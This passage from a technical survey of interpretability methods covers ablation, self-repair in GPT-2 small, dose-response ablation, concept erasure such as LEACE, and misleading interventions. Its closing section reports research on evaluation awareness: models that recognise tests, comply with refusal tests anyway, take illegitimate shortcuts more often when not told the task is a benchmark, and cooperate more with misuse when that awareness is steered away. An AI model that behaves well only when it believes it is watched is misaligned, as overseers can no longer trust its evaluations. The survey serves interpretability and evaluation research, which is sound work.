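Later work supports the concern about search methods. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hang Chen and colleagues, which showed that standard searches can miss redundant paths when either path is enough to produce the output. Chen and colleagues recovered these paths by combining ablation with the reverse experiment, which restores normal activations in a corrupted run. Ablating one of two sufficient paths changes nothing, but restoring one when both are corrupted brings the output back. Mueller had recommended using both kinds of experiment for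 this reason. How often two such paths are fully active at once in large models is a separate question.

### Ablating the backups after the main heads

Preemption is easier to study, because a researcher can remove the main component and look again. In the small network with a main component P and a backup B, removing P costs nothing, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs 1. Gong and colleagues turn this pattern into a score. If S is the set of main components, the score of another component u is

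score(u) = size(z_S − z_{S and u}) − size(z − z_u),

where z lists the model's scores for every possible next word, and the subscripts show what has been removed. "Size" is the variance of the changes in those scores, with each word weighted by its normal probability, averaged over the test inputs. An important component that works independently of S gets a score of zero, because its removal has the same effect whether or not S is present. A backup gets a high score.

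They also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always identify a backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the main component works and 0 when it is gone, and the backup's activation b is 1. In the intact network the output is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. An unused component with an activation of 1 would give the same measurements. But when q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup removes the output.

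On GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads and checked whether the eight documented backups came near the top. They measured this with the AUC, which is 1 if every backup ranks above every other head and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

| Ranking based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
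| The best of the scores from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Each head's effect after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| The increase in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40.

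The comparison somewhat favours the new method because, unlike the scores from the intact model, it uses evidence similar to that used to label the backups. Wang and colleagues had labelled them by removing the same three heads and measuring which others then influenced the output most. Gong and colleagues report an even higher AUC, 0.971, for the change in each head's direct contribution, which is close to Wang and colleagues' original measure.

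Their wider tests gave weaker results. In 12 cases covering four types of mechanism, they compared the scores with a separate measurement of how much each head contributed to the repair. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of the 12, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Freezing the backups

Heads can respond to an ablation without their response protecting the output. To test whether the backups' response does, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run on the same sentence. The backups still made their normal contribution but couldn't respond to the removal.

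| Condition | Average margin |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, eight backups frozen | About 1.72 |

Freezing the backups therefore caused a further drop of 0.57 ± 0.09. Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, but with a spread of 0.37, so some random sets may have had a considerable effect.

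This is the same kind of test as holding a contingency fixed in Halpern's definition, although Gong and colleagues don't make the comparison. The suspected cause is the set of three name movers, and the contingency is the set of eight backups at their actual values. Whether the name movers pass the test depends on the effect chosen. If the effect is "the right name leads by at least 2", then, going by the averages, it remains true when the name movers are removed but becomes false when the backups are also frozen. The name movers therefore meet a condition that they would fail under ordinary ablation. To count them as a cause, a researcher would still have to check that no smaller group of them is enough.

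The answer is different for the effect "the right name leads". An average margin of 1.72 still favours the right name, so this contingency doesn't show that the name movers caused the model to prefer it, though one with more heads might. In the unfrozen run, the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. Preventing that increase lowered the margin by only about half as much, which suggests that other components compensated for the frozen backups.

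Gong and colleagues use the experiment to show that the backups carry out the repair. Someone applying Halpern's definition would use it to decide whether the name movers caused the output. Both uses take the model off-distribution, as in the small network with a backup.

### Every replacement as a dose

The experiments so far compare a component's normal activation with one replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* varies the replacement gradually, which shows whether other components switch on suddenly or respond in proportion. It needs a scale for this, and builds one from pairs of inputs with opposite answers. If a component's activation is a on the present input and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value v is then a dose of

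λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner input. For the toy component, whose activation is 3 on the present input and 1 on the partner, the formula simplifies to λ = v − 2.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 1 | −1 |
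| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Resampled | 3 or 1 | 1 or −1 |

For another pair, with activations of 2.2 and 1.8, zero is a dose of −10, because it is far from both values compared with the small difference between them. The dose from mean ablation averages about 0 when both answers are equally common, but in individual pairs it sometimes exceeded 5 in either direction. For one of GPT-2 small's name movers, it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs.

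In the main experiments, four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the verdicts. The researchers gave the core various doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced the direction's value with its value on the partner statement, where the core was also dosed, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell.

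Within the range from −1 to 1, they describe the contribution of a direction r with a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is what the direction contributes at a dose of 0, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive γ_r is a relay, which passes the signal on.

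Suppose own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.5. In the normal run, the direction contributes −0.3, which works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.2. The slope is −0.5 in both runs, and the ablation only moves the network to another point on the same line. This is the sense in which compensation exists before any ablation, according to the study. A researcher who compares only these two runs will see a component that seems to start compensating after the ablation.

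Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the direction's contribution varied. The line was a good approximation, but a curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the total squared error on the new measurements, after adjusting for measurement noise. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer fitted.

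The study also tested GPT-2 small on the task with two names, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten other heads in the published circuit were in later layers, where they could respond. Seven of them fitted the law, all as counterweights. The strongest by far was a head that normally lowers the score of the name the model is about to predict, not a backup. Its slope of −0.89 was more than twice the size of the other six combined. By this measure, most of the compensation came from this head lowering the score less because the core was raising it less. Two of the documented backups hardly responded, but they might have if the third name mover had been disabled too.

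### One mechanism or several

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* presents its law as a single explanation of self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda conclude that there are probably several. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the law describes how the size of a response depends on the dose, while Rushing and Nanda's findings concern what produces the response. A backup that supplies 70% of whatever is missing and an eraser that subtracts 70% of whatever is there both give a straight line with the same slope, so finding such lines everywhere wouldn't show that the same mechanism produced them.

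A straight line does not rule out dormant backups either. In Gong and colleagues' example, the output is q + (1 − q)b. Suppose q can fall gradually from 1 to 0, and b is 1. Ablating the backup then lowers the output by 1 − q, which is a straight line starting at zero. The backup therefore fits the law even though it contributes nothing in the normal run, where q is 1. The law would fail for a backup that switched on only when q fell below, say, 0.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results do not rule out such components elsewhere.

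Normalisation seems to play a small part in these tasks. In the true-or-false experiments, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the directions the researchers checked. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the documented backups kept about 80% of the increase in their effect. Neither result shows that normalisation plays as small a part in other models or on ordinary text.

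Apart from the test on GPT-2 small, the evidence for the law also covers only one type of question and one position in the text. The researchers chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components in general. For now, the results are stronger evidence that many responses are gradual than that all self-repair has one cause.

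### When every patch works and no ablation does

A component can also look essential in one experiment and dispensable in another even when there is no self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simple model in which several components each add something to a score and the sign of the total decides the answer. Khemais compares counterfactual ablation, or patching, with editing the network's weights so that a component stops contributing. For a single component, the edit has the same effect on any run as removing its contribution directly.

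Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 on the present input and 1 on its partner, and the network adds a constant of 0.5. The score is −1 on the present input and 3.5 on the partner, so the two answers differ.

| Change to the present run | Score | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | |
| Patch one component from the partner | 0.5 | Yes |
| Remove one component | −0.5 | No |
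| Remove all three components | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one of the three components changes the answer, but removing any one of them doesn't. The other two components' contributions never changed, so they did not compensate for the removal, though a researcher who saw only these results might suspect that they had. Patching adds the difference between a component's two contributions, which is 1.5 here, while removal only cancels its present contribution, which adds 0.5. On the dose scale, patching is a dose of −1 and removal is a dose of ⅓, so removal moves the component only a third as far from its normal value.

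Removing a component sometimes has a larger effect than patching it. If a component contributes −5 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, while removing it adds 5 to the score. Khemais therefore concludes that neither measurement sets a limit on the other.

Small transformers trained to look up values in a list showed a similar mismatch. Some queries gave the key directly, and others gave it in a code that the network had to reverse. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block changed the answer in 85% of test pairs, yet ablating that block's contribution still left the network right on 57% of inputs. This confirms that the two tests can disagree in a trained network, but it shows redundancy less clearly than the example with three components, because the search found only one component that was sufficient by itself.

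In another of these networks, one head was necessary for plain queries only while the MLP block in the same layer was working. Without the head, the network wrongly decoded 93% of the plain queries. When Khemais also removed the MLP block, the network answered 99.7% of the plain queries correctly but treated 97.7% of the coded ones as plain.

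## Removing a whole concept from a model's activations

Many components can contribute to one concept, and each may also have other functions, so ablating whole components can remove more than the concept. To remove only the concept, researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern across the numbers in an activation that grows stronger or weaker as the concept varies. They then remove that pattern and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

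Removing a concept this way works only if the network stores it along one or a few directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and cites strong evidence that some concepts don't fit it.

### Projecting out grammatical number

A language model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". To find a direction for grammatical number, a researcher can average the activations from many plural sentences, average those from matching singular ones, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector u of length 1. The dot product u · h, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, gives the position of any activation h along that direction.

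Projection to zero sets this position to 0:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

The affine version moves it to the position of a reference point r, such as the average activation:

h′ = h − (u · h − u · r)u

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (5, 5) for "keys" and (2.6, 1.8) for "key", and r is the midpoint between them. A later layer adds the activation's two entries and subtracts 7.2 to get a score, which favours "are" if positive and "is" if negative.

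| Activation | Entries | Position along u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys", unchanged | (5, 5) | 7 | 2.8 |
| "key", unchanged | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | −2.8 |
| Either word, projected to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −7 |
| Either word, moved to the reference | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 0 |

Both methods make the two words indistinguishable, so they delete the same information. But projection to zero makes the network favour "is" two and a half times as strongly as a real singular noun does, while the affine version makes it favour neither verb. A researcher who tested projection to zero only on singular sentences would find that the network favoured the right verb more strongly after losing all information about number.

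The two results differ by the same vector, (u · r)u, on every input. A classifier trained on the altered activations can adjust its constant term to cancel that difference, so it performs equally well on either version. The network's later layers can't do this because their constant terms are fixed. A guarantee about what classifiers can recover from the activations therefore doesn't determine which replacement to use.

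### Amnesic probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing the information and measuring how much worse the language model BERT became at predicting words. They studied properties such as part of speech, and removed each one in a loop:

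1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing the most common category.

For a property with many categories, this could remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which might harm any model regardless of what they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the damaged model the correct labels for the property and retrained its later part. If accuracy recovered, the missing information was probably the property itself. This second control has the same weakness as ROAR, because the retrained part may use the labels in a way the original never did.

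They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt.

A random-direction control is easier to pass when a researcher removes only one direction, because a single random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied why chatbots say things like "I'm just an AI". In eight models, these disclaimers were more common when the input included the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. Maczan found a direction for the disclaimers in three of the models. Removing it made them rarer, while removing a random direction of the same size had little effect. The choice of direction therefore mattered, but the direction Maczan found could still carry information besides the disclaimer.

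### LEACE and the smallest sufficient change

The loop in amnesic probing is not guaranteed to remove as little as possible. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the loop with a single formula. It aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe can achieve a lower error than one that ignores the activation, for any of the standard (convex) error measures used in training. This holds exactly when every category has the same average activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE achieves linear guardedness, and that no affine method can do so with a smaller expected squared change to the activations.

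For a concept with two categories, the formula is

h′ = h − δ [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The formula moves the activation along δ, but uses w to decide how far.

The distinction matters when other information shares the direction. Suppose the second entry of an activation measures how common a noun is, and the first entry is the same value plus 1 for plurals or minus 1 for singulars. Both entries average 0, and grammatical number is unrelated to how common a noun is. A plural noun might have the activation (4, 3), and an equally common singular noun (2, 3). The plural and singular averages differ only in the first entry, so the affine projection sets that entry to its overall average and gives (0, 3). No noun with a second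 entry of 3 has a first entry near 0. LEACE gives (3, 3), halfway between the plural and the singular. It removes only the contribution of grammatical number, so it is closer to a matched counterfactual than to mean ablation.

Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of several language models in this way. The models' predictions became much worse, but removing random subspaces of the same size made little difference.

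### Unreadable but still present

Linearly guarded activations can still contain a good deal of information about the erased concept. Suppose that after erasure one entry is 0 for every singular noun, −1 for three-quarters of plural nouns and 3 for the other quarter. Both averages are 0, so a probe trained by logistic regression gives the entry zero weight. But classifying every noun with a value below −0.5 as plural gets all the singular nouns and three-quarters of the plural ones right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still rank pairs of cases correctly when the averages are equal.

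A nonlinear probe does better still, because any value other than 0 means the noun is plural. The MLP blocks in a transformer are nonlinear too, so later layers could use information that a linear probe misses. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after erasure, the concept may be irrelevant, or the network may still be using it.

LEACE estimates averages and covariances from a sample, and its guarantee holds for that sample but not automatically for new data. Equal averages overall can also hide differences within groups. If plurals score higher than singulars in questions and lower in statements, the differences may cancel, yet a probe trained only on questions can easily predict grammatical number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guardedness over all the data from a condition that must hold within each category of a task. LEACE also minimises the overall change to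 the activations, which doesn't necessarily protect the information that matters for a particular task. The paper describes a variant of linear erasure, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label a user wants to predict.

Some recent methods also try to remove nonlinear traces. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses a conditional autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation from a compressed code and a separate value for the concept. In the ideal case, where the code is statistically independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code. The guarantees weaken when the reconstruction is imperfect.

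Even perfect erasure of this kind doesn't determine which counterfactual to use. The original network can't process the code without further training, so a researcher who wants to see how the network behaves has to rebuild an activation. That requires a value for the concept, so the researcher must again choose singular, plural or something in between.

Nonlinear methods also make it easier to find structure that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues study maps that translate a network's activations into the variables of a simple algorithm. A researcher tests such a map by swapping a variable's value between two runs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can match any network to any algorithm. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on the task with two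 names in untrained language models with random weights. These results concern swapping values rather than deleting them, but they show that success with a flexible learned map can come more from the map's flexibility than from the network's structure.

### A direction that works through an idle pathway

Linear interventions can also mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 with a network of three neurons. In a version of their example adapted to grammatical number, x is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. Neurons 1 and 3 both equal x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so it equals x. It doesn't depend on neuron 1, although that neuron also encodes number, and neuron 2 contributes nothing despite its larger weight.

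A researcher now intervenes along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally.

| Run on a plural noun | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position along the direction taken from a singular noun | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Direction projected out | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 replaced with its average | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap reverses the output completely. Projecting the direction out has the same effect on the output as removing neuron 3, the real carrier. A probe along the direction also identifies grammatical number perfectly, because of neuron 1. Yet in a normal run, neither of the direction's two neurons contributes to the output. The intervention uses the information in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2. Replacing each neuron separately with its value on the singular noun would have no effect, which would expose the problem.

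Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the 2023 paper's technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to the way those experiments trained and evaluated their directions. The three-neuron example is still a warning, but the reply means that splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part isn't enough to discredit it. A part that never varies on one set of sentences may also vary on another, so whether it counts as dormant depends on the inputs a researcher has tried.

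In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) looked at how often such interventions produce activations unlike natural ones. They found a measurable shift with three common techniques, including one that moves activations along the difference between two averages. They call a shift "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the claim being made, because a shift that doesn't change the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

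One partial remedy is to penalize unnatural activations when training the intervention. In a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the shift without making the intervention less accurate. A strict enough penalty would rule out the misleading direction in the three-neuron network, because neuron 2 is never −1 in a normal run.

### Suppressing representations of being tested

Developers now apply similar methods to models they are about to release. Many of the tests in system cards, the reports on capabilities and risks that developers publish with their models, put the model in an invented situation. Recent models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Since late 2025, developers have reported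 experiments that weaken a model's internal representations of being tested and check whether its behaviour changes.

The usual intervention is steering, which subtracts a fixed multiple of a direction:

h′ = h − αu

Unlike projection, steering doesn't erase anything. With α = 4, "keys" moves from position 7 to 3, the normal position of "key", but "key" moves from 3 to −1. They remain 4 apart, so a probe can still tell them apart perfectly.

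Anthropic tried this on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company as reporting "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, while results on other evaluations changed little. According to Mowshowitz, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unstated awareness of them.

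Anthropic included another such experiment in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of that card, describes a similar pattern of more cooperation with misuse and limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, and found significant effects on safety behaviour that differed between models.

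Later system cards give more attention to detecting a model's awareness of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies this method to an early version of the model. In one simulated conversation covering many months of emotional support, the model behaved well, and the descriptions referred to a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Awareness of being tested therefore doesn't always improve behaviour, and suppressing it could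 make the test results better or worse.

Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, showed awareness of being evaluated that was connected to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge model produced the 43% figure by reading descriptions of activations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without an intervention, it is hard to know whether the model would have chosen differently if it had lacked that awareness.

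### A world with the test but not the awareness

Suppose conversations from tests average 7 along the direction for test awareness, and conversations from real use average 3. Subtracting 4 moves a typical test conversation to the real-use average. Subtracting 8 moves it to −1, which may be lower than the value of any real conversation. Because conversations start at different positions, an amount that is right for one can be too much for another.

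Subtracting 2 moves the conversation to the midpoint, 5, but that isn't necessarily neutral. In the example with "keys", the midpoint produced no preference because the later layer's constant happened to put the boundary there. In a given network, 5 might represent a strong suspicion. A better neutral reference might come from texts where the question hardly arises, such as recipes.

Even a perfect match along the direction doesn't recreate real use, because the conversation still contains whatever gave the test away, such as an implausible company or a convenient opportunity to cheat, and other activations still reflect those clues. In ordinary operation, the clues and the awareness tend to occur together. The steered run is like Lewis's small miracle, which keeps the past the same and breaks the link at one point. This is a reasonable way to test whether this representation affected this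 response.

Developers also want to know what the model would do for real users. That is closer to a backtracking question, because if the situation were real, the text would be different too. Developers can use suppression to answer it only if the clues affect behaviour solely through the suppressed representation and that representation has no other role in the response.

Changing the input instead of the activations avoids the unnatural combination but changes more at once. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative. The line may also have hinted at what the graders wanted,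 so we can't attribute the drop to awareness alone.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result, and which is right depends on what else the representation does. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case it would also do this with real requests, and suppressing the representation removed a defence the model normally has. A random-direction control can't separate these explanations, because this particular direction would matter under both. Mowshowitz thinks the second should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to check whether the representation is active during real misuse attempts, and whether suppressing it there makes the model more cooperative.
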